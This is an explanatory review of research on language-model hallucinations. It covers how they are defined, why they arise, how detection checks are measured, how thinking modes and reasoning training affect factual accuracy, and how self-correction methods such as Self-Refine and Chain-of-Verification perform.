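# Using the reasoning of language models to detect and reduce hallucinations in complex tasks

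## What hallucinations are and what it means to check for them

A hallucination is content that a language model presents as sound but that is false or unsupported by the evidence behind the task. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write fluently even when the content is wrong, so a reader cannot spot an invented dosage or quotation from the prose alone.

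Much recent work tries to catch or prevent hallucinations through step-by-step reasoning. A model may reason before it answers, check its own draft, compare each statement with a document, or search another model's reasoning for a faulty step. The practical test of each method is whether the checked answer is better than the unchecked one would have been. Applying that test requires some agreement on what counts as an error.

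### Factuality and faithfulness

The definition contains two tests, and a claim can pass one and fail the other. A claim is factual if it is true, and faithful to the source if the document, data or tool output that the model received supports it.

A true statement can be unfaithful. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, discuss a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. The article never gives the year of the election. An early GPT model, tuned to write one-sentence summaries, supplied "2016", which is correct, and so did the journalist who wrote the BBC's own summary. The year is true, and nothing in the article supports it. (The same machine summary also called the candidate "Zac Goldwin", and no Conservative MP of that name exists.)

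A faithful statement can likewise be false. *The Map of Misbelief*, a 2025 paper on detecting hallucinations, gives the example of a source text that dates Google's founding to 2001. A model that answers 2001 is faithful to the text but wrong, while the correct answer, 1998, would be unfaithful. Something similar happened in 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. A team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström at the University of Gothenburg invented an eye condition, bixonimania, and put two blog posts and two research reports about it online. Within months, Microsoft's Copilot was calling it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light. Checking those answers against the planted reports would have turned up support for the disease, though it might also have turned up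 a statement in at least one report that the entire paper was made up.

How much an unfaithful statement matters depends on the task and on the model. In the study by Maynez and colleagues, trained annotators read 500 articles, each with four machine summaries and one by a journalist. More than 70% of the single-sentence summaries contained hallucinated content. Most of it was added material rather than a distortion of the article, and over 90% of the additions were wrong. For those systems, a departure from the source was therefore a good sign of a factual error. It was a weaker sign for the models with the most prior training on general text, whose additions were more often true. Maynez and colleagues accept the use of background knowledge in a summary if the result is accurate, but they note that researchers disagree on this.

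Researchers also disagree about what "hallucination" means. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces the term to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Some researchers still want to reserve it for failures of that kind. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts this narrower usage, arguing that judging factuality takes an outside authority, while anyone can compare a response with the evidence the model should have used. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li et al., 2026), a survey of 312 papers and company reports, ties the term to whatever standard of support the task sets. That seems the most workable choice for complex tasks, which often require both faithfulness to a source and factual accuracy. For example, a memo on a clinical trial should match the trial report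 in its figures and be factually accurate in everything else.

The definition also requires that the model present the content as sound. A model that replies "I don't know", or "I am not sure, but perhaps 1998", has not hallucinated. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so.

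### Where false statements come from

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It uses all the text so far, including the user's request, to compute a probability for each possible next token. It then picks one, usually from among the most likely, appends it, and repeats. The model learns these probabilities in training, first from a very large body of text and later from examples and ratings of good answers. This process doesn't look up facts. If a fact occurs often in the training text, the true continuation will usually be the most likely one, but for a rare fact the model may have learned little more than the general form of an answer.

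In *Hallucinations in LLMs*, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) trace many hallucinations to models absorbing statistical correlations rather than grounded facts. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025) notes that the training objective favors coherent text that fits its context over accurate text. Common ways of scoring models add to the problem by rewarding a guess over an admission of ignorance.

Invented references are a clear example of hallucination. *Confabulated references in the age of AI* describes how a chatbot can make up a plausible author list, title, journal and even page numbers for an article that does not exist. It cites a test by Gravel and colleagues in which 41 of the 59 references that ChatGPT gave with its medical answers were fabricated.

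By late 2026 this failure had almost disappeared from the newest models. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026), a Stanford study dated November 2, retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. One was a 2023 finding by Walters and Wilder that 55% of the citations were fake when ChatGPT wrote short literature reviews. On the same prompts, recent models such as GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricate a citation, though some models still do. The study counts a finding as expired when a fifth or less of the original effect remains. By that measure, 44% of the findings had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% persisted and 6% had grown stronger. The weakened findings include hallucination in niche subjects and the invention of software package names. The output of earlier models also remains in circulation.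 *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

### Why errors in multi-step work are hard to see

An invented reference is easier to detect than a mistake inside a long piece of reasoning, because the reader can check whether the cited work exists.

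A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before its answer. Developers train it largely through reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that earn a reward. The reward may depend on the final answer or on the individual steps. The model still generates one token at a time, but it can use each intermediate result in later steps. This lets it solve problems that it could not solve in one go, and gives it a chance to detect and correct its mistakes. Any mistake it doesn't detect becomes part of the input to everything it writes afterward. Researchers disagree about whether reasoning models hallucinate more or less than other models.

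Yu and colleagues analyze a trace in which a model gave the remainder of 1024 divided by 33 as 29 instead of 1. It made three more such mistakes and used the wrong values in later multiplications. The final answer agreed with the trace, so comparing the two would have revealed no contradiction, and correcting only the final number would have left the errors in the derivation. Models also sometimes reach a correct answer through unsupported reasoning. People sometimes disagree about where a trace went wrong. Two members of the survey's team independently annotated 48 traces and agreed on the location of the first error, or that there was none, in 41.

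A reasoning trace is itself generated text, and it may not show what determined the answer. Checking whether its statements are true is a separate task from finding out whether they influenced the answer.

This invented example combines several of these errors. A hospital analyst gives a model a trial report and asks for a short memo. According to the report, 18 of 120 treated patients and 30 of 100 untreated patients relapsed. The two groups were otherwise comparable. The memo contains five claims.

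| | Claim in the memo | Assessment | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 patients received the treatment. | Correct | The report |
| 2 | 12 of them relapsed. | A misreading of 18 | The report |
| 3 | The relapse rate among treated patients was therefore 10%. | Valid arithmetic on a wrong premise; the rate was 15% | The report and a recalculation |
| 4 | Treatment therefore cut relapses by 20%. | Confuses percentage points with percent, and reuses the wrong 10% | The report and the definition of a percentage reduction |
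| 5 | A named 2019 review agrees. | The review does not exist | A search of the literature |

Claim 4 contains two errors, a misread count and a confusion of percentage points with percent, and correcting only one of them can make the answer worse. The untreated rate was 30%. A fall from 30% to 10% is 20 percentage points, but it is a reduction of about 67%. With the correct count of 18, the treated rate is 15%, so the fall is 15 points and the reduction is 50%. A checker that caught only the confusion of units would replace 20% with 67%, and the memo would then overstate the benefit instead of understating it. A checker that caught only the misread count would replace 20% with 15%, which is even further from the correct figure of 50%.

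In the terms of the survey by Yu and colleagues, claims 2 and 5 are unsupported premises, and fixing them means going back to a source. Claim 4 contains an invalid inference, so its rule needs correcting. Claims 3 and 4 both reuse an earlier error, so they need reworking once claim 2 is corrected.

### The four parts of a check

Any check involves a unit to judge, evidence, a judge and an action that follows the verdict. Two procedures called "verification" may differ in all four.

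The unit being checked can be the whole answer, a sentence, a step of reasoning or a single claim, meaning one statement small enough to be true, false or undecided by itself. The choice affects the verdict. Number 3 in the memo is false as a claim, because the rate was not 10%, but valid as a step, because 12 divided by 120 is 10%. A verdict of "wrong" on the whole memo would be correct, but the analyst would not learn from it what to fix. Yu and colleagues observe, however, that locating an error more precisely helps only when it changes what someone can repair.

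The available evidence limits what any checker can find, however capable it is. A checker that sees only the memo can confirm the division in claim 3 but cannot tell that 12 should be 18. If it also has the report, it can settle the first four claims. Claim 5 depends on what the analyst asked for. If the memo had to be based strictly on the report, claim 5 fails because the report doesn't mention the review. If the memo could draw on outside knowledge, the review's absence from the report doesn't settle the claim, and the right verdict is "undecided", which does not count as passing, until someone searches for the review. Failing to find it would not strictly prove that it doesn't exist, although its absence from the named journal's contents for 2019 would come close.

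The judge, or checker, may be a person, a conventional program, a second model or the model that wrote the answer. A program can check the division in claim 3 almost infallibly, but it can't judge whether the review supports the conclusion. The model that wrote the memo can consider both, but it may misread the same table in the same way twice. A second model may or may not make the same mistake.

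After reaching a verdict on a claim, the system can leave the claim alone, correct it, delete it, look for more evidence, pass it to a person, or abstain, which means declining to answer or saying that it does not know. Good detection does not guarantee a good decision, because a system can detect its own uncertainty and still release an answer that it should have withheld. In the memo, flagging claim 2 is of little use unless the system also recalculates claims 3 and 4.

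### Measuring a check

Recall and the false-positive rate measure how well a checker tells hallucinations from sound claims. Recall is the share of hallucinations it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of sound claims it flags.

- Recall = hallucinated claims flagged ÷ all hallucinated claims
- False-positive rate = sound claims flagged ÷ all sound claims

Suppose a batch of memos contains 500 claims, of which 100 are hallucinations and 400 are sound. A checker flags 70 of the hallucinations and 40 of the sound claims. Its recall is 70/100, or 70%, and its false-positive rate is 40/400, or 10%. Neither figure means much without the other, because a checker that flags everything has perfect recall. Of the 390 claims that pass, 30 are hallucinations, or about 8%, compared with 20% before the check.

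The same checker may not be worth running on a better model's output. If only 10 of the 500 claims are hallucinations, it will catch 7 and also flag 49 of the 490 sound claims, so seven out of eight warnings will be false alarms. A person who looks into each warning loses some time, but a system that automatically deletes every flagged claim loses 49 good claims to remove 7 bad ones.

Recall also depends on what the test counts as a hallucination. Kim and colleagues ran existing detection methods on two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Under ordinary instructions, the seven methods that look for signs of uncertainty missed about 23% of the replies in which the model expressed doubt and about 35% of its confident errors. A test that counts both as hallucinations will therefore overstate how well these methods catch confident errors, which readers are likely to believe.

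Evaluating a system that can abstain also requires measuring its coverage, the share of questions it answers, and its selective risk, the error rate among those answers.

- Coverage = questions answered ÷ questions asked
- Selective risk = wrong answers ÷ questions answered

If a system answers all of 200 questions and gets 40 wrong, its coverage is 100% and its selective risk is 20%. Suppose it instead abstains on the 50 questions where a checker raises a warning, and 15 of the remaining 150 answers are wrong. Coverage falls to 75% and selective risk to 10%, because the system has withheld 25 wrong answers and 25 right ones. This is probably a good exchange if someone will act on each answer without further review, but a poor one if a specialist was going to review all 200 anyway.

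## How thinking before answering changes the number of false claims

The simplest way to use reasoning against hallucination is to let the model think before it answers. Many current models have a thinking mode, in which the model writes a reasoning trace before its answer. When this mode is off, the same model answers directly. Thinking provides no document, search result or second opinion, so any gain in accuracy must come from what the model learned in training or from the question itself.

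It is easy to see why thinking helps in mathematics, but harder to see why it should help with a question whose answer cannot be derived, such as what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame.

### How thinking helps a model recall facts

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni et al., 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B on questions of this kind, with thinking on and off and without search. It used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected set of hard factual questions with short answers, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, a set made by inserting different names into fixed templates.

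The researchers sampled up to 100 answers per question with and without thinking, and computed pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If thinking only made likely answers likelier, the two modes would converge as k grew, because 100 direct attempts would produce the right answer anyway. Instead, the gap persisted and often widened. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, thinking nearly doubled pass@k at some values of k. Thinking therefore produced correct answers that the model almost never gave directly. However, a user who receives one answer benefits only from the rise in pass@1, which was often smaller.

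The gain does not seem to come from breaking complex questions into parts. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions ask for a single fact. The other 10% did not benefit detectably more, although there were too few of them for a precise comparison.

Gekhman and colleagues found evidence for two other mechanisms, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. One is extra computation. A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so it does more before answering if the preceding text is longer. To test this, they replaced each reasoning trace with the phrase "Let me think", repeated to the same length, and had the model answer from there. Accuracy was 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, compared with 20.6% with thinking off, and 55.4% on EntityQuestions, compared with 45.7%. The model did worse when the phrase appeared only once, still in thinking mode, so length matters apart from any advantage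 that training may have given that mode. On SimpleQA-Verified the benefit grew up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined, and filler never fully matched real thinking.

The Pennington question illustrates this mechanism. The model answered 2019 when it responded directly and 2018, the correct year, when it thought first. Its trace contained little except a restatement of the question and a plan for a search it could not run. The model also answered 2018 when given filler of the same length, but it answered incorrectly when given a single "Let me think".

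The other mechanism, which Gekhman and colleagues call factual priming, is that recalling related facts makes the wanted fact easier to retrieve. They extracted the facts from each trace, removed any that restated the question or gave away the answer, and gave the remaining list to the same model with thinking off. This recovered most of the gain in pass@k from thinking and clearly beat a meaningless list of similar length. In one example, the model wrongly answered "Jitari Malla" when asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking off. When it thought first, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. With thinking off again, it still answered correctly when given the list without the tenth king's entry. When given filler instead of the list, it named the seventh king.

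### False facts in the trace

The model generates the related facts itself, so some are false. Gekhman and colleagues collected 100 traces per question and used Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search to check each extracted fact separately. They excluded traces that contained no facts or that Gemini could not classify. They called a trace clean if all its facts were correct and hallucinated if any were false.

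On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of clean traces led to a correct final answer, compared with 26.4% of hallucinated ones. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

These gaps do not prove that a false fact in the trace causes a wrong answer. An obscure question makes both more likely, so pooling all the questions would produce a gap even if the false facts had no effect on the answers. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared clean and hallucinated traces for the same question, using only questions with at least ten of each. They fitted a line to the accuracy of the hallucinated traces plotted against that of the clean ones. A slope of 1 would suggest no difference, but the slope was 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions.

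This removes the difficulty of the question as an explanation, but others remain. The model may confuse two people with similar names, and that confusion may cause both the false fact and the wrong answer. A trace that lists many facts also has more chances to include a false one, so the two groups may differ in length as well as in accuracy. The slopes are weaker evidence than they look, since some rates are based on as few as ten traces, and noise of that kind tends to flatten a fitted line even when there is no effect. Yu and colleagues point out in their October 2026 survey that the researchers observed the false facts and did not insert them. To show that a false fact causes a wrong answer, someone would have to change one true fact in a trace to a false one, leave everything else alone and see whether the answer changed.

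False facts recalled in a reasoning trace can help flag wrong answers, whether or not they caused the errors. Gekhman and colleagues simulated a system that answers only from traces whose recalled facts are all correct. Expected accuracy rose from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. This filter needs a checker with web search, so the gain comes from outside evidence as well as from thinking.

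### When thinking makes an answer worse

Thinking can raise a model's average accuracy and still make it get many questions wrong that it would otherwise have answered correctly. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, counted both the gains and the losses by running five sizes of Qwen3 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with thinking off and then on. Another model compared each answer with the reference answer. The two accuracy columns below are calculated from their counts, and all figures are percentages of all questions.

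| Qwen3 size (parameters) | Correct when answering directly | Wrong answers corrected by thinking | Correct answers overturned by thinking | Correct with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 24.70 | 12.32 | 5.38 | 31.64 |
| 4 billion | 39.79 | 12.15 | 5.83 | 46.11 |
| 8 billion | 52.18 | 11.74 | 7.50 | 56.42 |
| 14 billion | 59.11 | 10.45 | 6.75 | 62.81 |
| 32 billion | 61.19 | 10.22 | 6.27 | 65.14 |

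Thinking before answering helped at every model size, but it also turned some correct answers into wrong ones. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 52.18% without thinking, and 7.50 points of that, about one in seven of its correct answers, became wrong when it thought first. Always picking the correct answer when either mode produced one would have scored 63.9%, well above either mode alone. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because a model that samples its answers can also give different answers when it answers the same question twice without thinking.

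Wang and colleagues read the reasoning traces for the overturned answers and found many expressions of doubt, such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure". They argue that more thinking about a half-remembered fact produces no new evidence, but gives the model more chances to confuse one name with another or follow a loose association. They then trained models to avoid such reversals.

The effect of thinking also depends on the type of question. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tested models on small simulated worlds, where a program tracks the true state of everything and can score each answer automatically. In the main test, the model reads a description of a grid of rooms containing objects, doors, fire and water, and answers questions about it. Some questions are about what is there, while others are about what will happen, such as which squares a person will still be able to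 cross after a flood has spread.

When thinking was turned on, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 made fewer errors in reading the described world, down from 3.7% to 1.7%, but more errors about cause and effect, up from 20.1% to 25.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's reading errors likewise fell from 2.8% to 1.1%, while its causal errors rose from 19.7% to 24.0%. Liu and colleagues hypothesize, but did not test directly, that careful rereading can answer a question about what the text states, whereas a prediction requires the model to imagine intermediate states, and it may invent something at each one.

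Thinking can also make predictions more accurate. In the chess part of the benchmark, the causal questions ask about the position after one or two hypothetical moves. Thinking reduced the error rate on these questions from 50% to 48% for Opus 4.6 and from 52% to 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. Across all the chess questions, GPT-5.5's error rate was 48.3% without thinking and 0.3% with it.

Unequal token limits might explain part of such gains. Unless they specified otherwise, Liu and colleagues allowed 256 tokens for an answer and another 16,000 for thinking, so the direct mode had little room to work anything out. The limits cannot easily explain the rise in causal errors in the grid worlds, however, because the thinking mode did worse there despite having more room.

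A third part of the benchmark uses long records of software work in a computer terminal. Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose steadily with more thinking, from 79.2% to 86.2%. GPT-5.5 also improved overall, but on questions whose correct answer may be "cannot determine", it did worse at three of its four thinking levels than with no thinking. More thinking can apparently help a model find an answer but also make it less likely to say when the answer can't be determined.

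### Facts that a model gets right on their own

*Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether false statements in a model's trace occur because the model never learned the facts. The study used two small models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Thinking, and 2,500 problems from a dataset that it also used for mathematical training. A much larger Qwen3 model judged each final answer. If the answer was wrong, the judge located the faulty step and decided whether it contained a factual error or conflicted with the context. It rewrote each factual error as a question, which the researchers then put to the original model on its own.

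In nearly 70% of the cases with a hallucination, the model misstated something during its reasoning that it stated correctly when asked about it separately. Missing knowledge accounted for a small share of the hallucinations, and for very few of the thinking model's errors.

The 70% figure depends heavily on the judge, which located the error and wrote the new question. A clearer wording might have made the question easier. One correct reply is also a lenient test of knowledge, because a model that gets a fact right half the time will pass half the time. But *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports a related result from larger models on a different task. GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models had to choose between two similar scientists using a description that included one fact ruling out one of them. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% in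 the setting that gave only the names. Many errors persisted even when the model correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts.

When a model has the relevant knowledge but misapplies it, someone checking the trace may be able to expose the error just by asking the model about the suspect statement separately. If the model lacks the knowledge, only an outside source can supply it.

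### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

The experiments with thinking on and off test the same model both ways, whereas people in the dispute over reasoning models usually compare models that also differ in training data, size and how readily they answer "I don't know".

Much of the dispute goes back to April 2025, when OpenAI published the *o3 and o4 mini system card*, the safety report for the two models. It included results on PersonQA, an internal set of questions about people. The hallucination rate was 16% for the older reasoning model o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for the smaller o4-mini. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, found the change interesting but doubted that it deserved the many headlines that followed. He could find no further details of the test.

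All three of those models are reasoning models, so the result could not show that reasoning models hallucinate more than others. OpenAI attributed the difference between o1 and o3 to o3 making more claims, correct and incorrect. The published figures fit this account. Accuracy rose from 47% for o1 to 59% for o3. If the accuracy and hallucination rates are both shares of all questions, coverage rose from about 63% to 92%, and selective risk rose from about 25% to 36% because more of the extra answers were wrong than right.

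*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, and found that the results depended on how the reasoning models were trained. Some developers first train a model on examples of long reasoning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, and then apply reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. All four models trained this way were more accurate than their counterparts on both tests. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 28.5% on SimpleQA against 23.8% for DeepSeek-V3, and 79.0% on TriviaQA against 76.8%.

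The three models trained with reinforcement learning alone did worse on TriviaQA, with accuracy falling from 45.4% to 15.5% in the worst case. Five others were only fine-tuned, usually on reasoning text from a stronger model, and their average accuracy over the two tests fell by 0.4 to 9.6 points.

Yao and colleagues describe two behaviors that were more common in models trained with the weaker recipes. In flaw repetition, the model repeatedly rewords the same mistaken line of thought. In think–answer mismatch, which mainly affected models trained with reinforcement learning alone, the final answer does not follow from the reasoning trace.

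These comparisons are imperfect evidence about hallucination. Yao and colleagues measured accuracy, so a model that gets stuck in a loop and never answers scores the same as one that confidently invents an answer. The type of comparison also varied, since Qwen3-32B was tested in two modes of the same model, while the DeepSeek comparison used two separately released models. No recipe had more than five examples.

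Later work has nevertheless simplified this result. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites Yao and colleagues among the work "consistently finding" higher rates of hallucination in reasoning models, which is not what they found. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) is more accurate. It reports growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, but notes that researchers still debate whether this applies to models with the full training recipe.

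*PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models at the limits of their knowledge, found higher hallucination rates in reasoning models than in other models. The reasoning models were more likely to abstain when a question asked whether something existed, but they failed substantially more often on the other types of question. A larger reasoning budget did not increase the hallucination rate, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less with a medium budget than with a low one. The length of the thinking therefore cannot fully explain the higher rates.

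The next generation of commercial models went the other way. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company tested two older and two newer models on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing available. GPT-4o and gpt-5-main are the faster models, and o3 and gpt-5-thinking are the reasoning models. OpenAI gives these figures:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
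|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

In the older pair, the reasoning model was about as unreliable as the faster one. In the newer pair, the reasoning model made less than half as many incorrect claims per hundred, and its responses contained more correct claims, so it did not reduce errors by saying less. Another language model with web access graded the claims. Human reviewers agreed with it on 75% of them, and OpenAI's inspection of the disagreements suggested that the grader tended to find more of the real errors than the reviewers did. This grading is fairly rough for measuring a rate of 4.5%, though the gap between 4.5% and 12.7% is large.

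On open-ended factual prompts from public tests, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, with or without browsing. The gap was much smaller on SimpleQA without the web, where gpt-5-thinking hallucinated on 40% of questions, against 46% for o3 and 47% for gpt-5-main. The largest difference on SimpleQA was between two small reasoning models, o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini. They had similar accuracy (24% and 22%), but their hallucination rates were 75% and 26%. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained far more often, and this changed the hallucination rate more than any of the gaps between reasoning and non-reasoning models on the same test.

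OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. Astra was also less likely to repeat the flagged error. OpenAI chose these conversations because models are prone to hallucinate in them, so the error rates don't represent ordinary use, and a test built from earlier models' mistakes may overstate a newer model's improvement. The gains were largest at the settings with very little reasoning, which suggests that they did not depend on longer thinking.

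Artificial Analysis (2026), an outside company that benchmarks models, also found that the hallucination rate on its knowledge test fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for Astra at maximum effort, with no loss of accuracy. This rate is the share of questions answered wrongly out of all those not answered correctly, so a model can lower it by abstaining. Two months earlier, the company had found that Sol was slightly more accurate than GPT-5.5 but had a higher hallucination rate. So the rate can rise or fall from one reasoning model to the next, probably more because of training in when to abstain than because of reasoning.

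### What a fair test would require

Behind the dispute is a more precise question: does making a model better at reasoning make it less reliable about facts? Yu and colleagues propose a test. It asks whether one specified intervention improves reasoning and reduces factual reliability under matched conditions. In symbols, the effect is present when

ΔR > δ<sub>R</sub> and ΔF < −δ<sub>F</sub>

Here ΔR is the change in reasoning ability and ΔF is the change in factual reliability. Each is the result with the intervention minus the result without it. The margins δ<sub>R</sub> and δ<sub>F</sub> are the smallest changes that would matter, and the researchers must choose them in advance.

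Suppose a team switches on thinking in one model and changes nothing else. Accuracy rises from 60% to 75% on mathematics and falls from 50% to 45% on factual questions. If both margins are 2 points, the measured changes meet the criterion. The team must also rule out chance, which requires the whole range of plausible values for each change to lie beyond its margin. If the true drop in factual accuracy could be as small as 1 point, the test is inconclusive.

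Under matched conditions, the same graders judge answers to the same questions with and without the intervention. A study of thinking mode must also keep the model and its other settings fixed. A study of training must start both versions from the same base model and control the other training choices.

Yu and colleagues reviewed 58 sources that might have met this criterion, and none did. Dropping the requirements about margins and statistical uncertainty made no difference. The studies fail for different reasons:

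- Yao and colleagues compared whole training recipes, in which data, rewards and optimization changed together, and had no separate measure of reasoning ability.
- Gekhman and colleagues kept the model fixed, but thinking improved recall overall. The harmful association appeared only when they sorted the traces afterward.
- A comparison of Qwen3's two modes found some overturned answers within an overall factual gain. The prompts and the settings for choosing tokens also differed between the modes.
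- Studies that vary the thinking budget often do fix the model and the task. But they count tokens, which is not the same as measuring reasoning ability, and a change in the model's willingness to answer affects the results.
- One training study measured both mathematics and factuality, but changed the training for both at once.

*HalluWorld* comes fairly close to isolating the effect of thinking, because it changes the thinking mode of a single model. For Opus 4.6, thinking reduced the overall error rate in chess from 33.3% to 24.7% but raised it in the grid worlds from 5.9% to 6.4%. The increase in the grid worlds is very small, however, and the two modes had different limits on output length. Some questions, such as where a flood will spread, also test reasoning themselves.

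The lack of a proven trade-off does not show that reasoning is harmless. A study can fail to meet Yu and colleagues' standard of proof simply because nobody measured both outcomes or held the training constant. Showing that reasoning is harmless would require matched experiments that were precise enough to detect a meaningful loss of factual accuracy and found none. Even those results would be averages. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model became more accurate overall with thinking, but it still replaced a correct answer with a wrong one on 7.5% of the questions.

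## Re-checking an answer by reasoning alone

Reasoning before or after answering can fix a wrong answer, but it can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. In self-correction, a model reviews and revises its own answer without new evidence such as search results, the output of running its code, or feedback on whether the answer was right. A second model can review the answer instead, but without new evidence it also has only its training and the text it is given.

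Researchers proposed the best-known of these methods in 2023, for models that did not yet write long reasoning traces. The original scores are out of date, but later studies still use the procedures.

### Critique and revise

The most direct approach is to ask a model what is wrong with its draft and then have it fix the problem. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, turned this into a loop in which one model does everything:

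1. The model writes a first answer.
2. It rereads the request and the answer, and writes feedback. The prompt contains examples of feedback that points to a particular phrase and proposes a particular change.
3. It rewrites the answer in light of the feedback.

Steps 2 and 3 repeat, with all earlier drafts and feedback still in the prompt, until the feedback signals that the answer is good enough or the loop has run four times.

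The loop raised scores by an average of about 20 percentage points across seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. The big gains were on tasks with many acceptable answers, such as making a line of dialogue more engaging, and several of the scores were based on which version a judge preferred. On grade-school mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong, scores barely changed. GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1%, ChatGPT rose from 74.8% to 75.0%, and GPT-4 from 92.9% to 93.1%.

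The reason is that the models rarely detected their mistakes. ChatGPT's feedback on the mathematics problems was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, although about a quarter of its answers were wrong. Even if all its criticisms had been of wrong answers, it would have caught less than 25% of them. The gain rose to more than 5 points when the model received an outside signal that its current answer was incorrect.

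One of the large gains can also be explained by a difference between the prompts. ChatGPT had to write text that included up to 30 given concepts, and its score rose from 44% to 67% after self-correction. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that the feedback prompt explained this requirement more fully than the original request did. When they put the full requirement in the original request, the first draft scored 81.8%, and a round of self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

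### Chain-of-Verification

A request to find problems leaves it to the model to decide where to look. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, replaced it with specific questions. Their method has four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test the facts in it.
3. It answers those questions.
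4. It rewrites the draft, dropping or changing whatever the answers contradict.

In one example, ChatGPT included Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg in a list of politicians born in New York City. The second step produced the questions "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" and "Where was Michael Bloomberg born?". ChatGPT correctly answered Chicago and Boston, and the final list omitted both politicians.

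If the model can see the draft during step 3, it may repeat the claim it is supposed to test. For example, a draft that places Clinton's birth in New York makes "New York" a more likely answer to the question. Dhuliawala and colleagues compared several versions of the method. In the joint version, the model writes both the questions and the answers in one prompt, with the draft in view. In the factored version, the model answers each question in a separate prompt that contains neither the draft nor the other questions. A further version adds another prompt for each question, in which the model compares the answer with the draft and states whether they conflict.

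They tested these on biographies written by Llama 65B, an open model from Meta. A program with access to Wikipedia-style evidence scored the facts.

| Method | Facts supported | Facts per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9% | 16.6 |
| Joint | 60.8% | 12.8 |
| Factored | 63.7% | 11.7 |
| Factored, with explicit comparison | 71.4% | 12.3 |

On biographies, the method removed mostly errors. Multiplying the two columns gives rough counts of nine supported facts and seven unsupported ones in the draft, compared with nine supported and 3.5 unsupported in the best version. On lists of people by profession and birthplace, the best version cut wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68 per list, but it also cut correct names from 0.59 to 0.38, a loss of over a third.

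The method works because a model can fail to use a fact in a long answer and still supply it when asked directly. About 17% of the names on Llama's lists belonged there, but the model answered about 70% of the individual verification questions correctly. These percentages measure different things, since the model can list a wrong name and still correctly answer where that person was born. Hu, Hu and colleagues later found a similar pattern in reasoning traces.

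Open questions such as "Where was she born?" also worked slightly better than yes-or-no questions on a harder list task. Precision, the share of names on the final lists that were correct, was 22% with open questions and 19% with yes-or-no questions. A yes-or-no question repeats the draft's claim in the prompt, and in Dhuliawala and colleagues' examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with such claims whether they were right or wrong.

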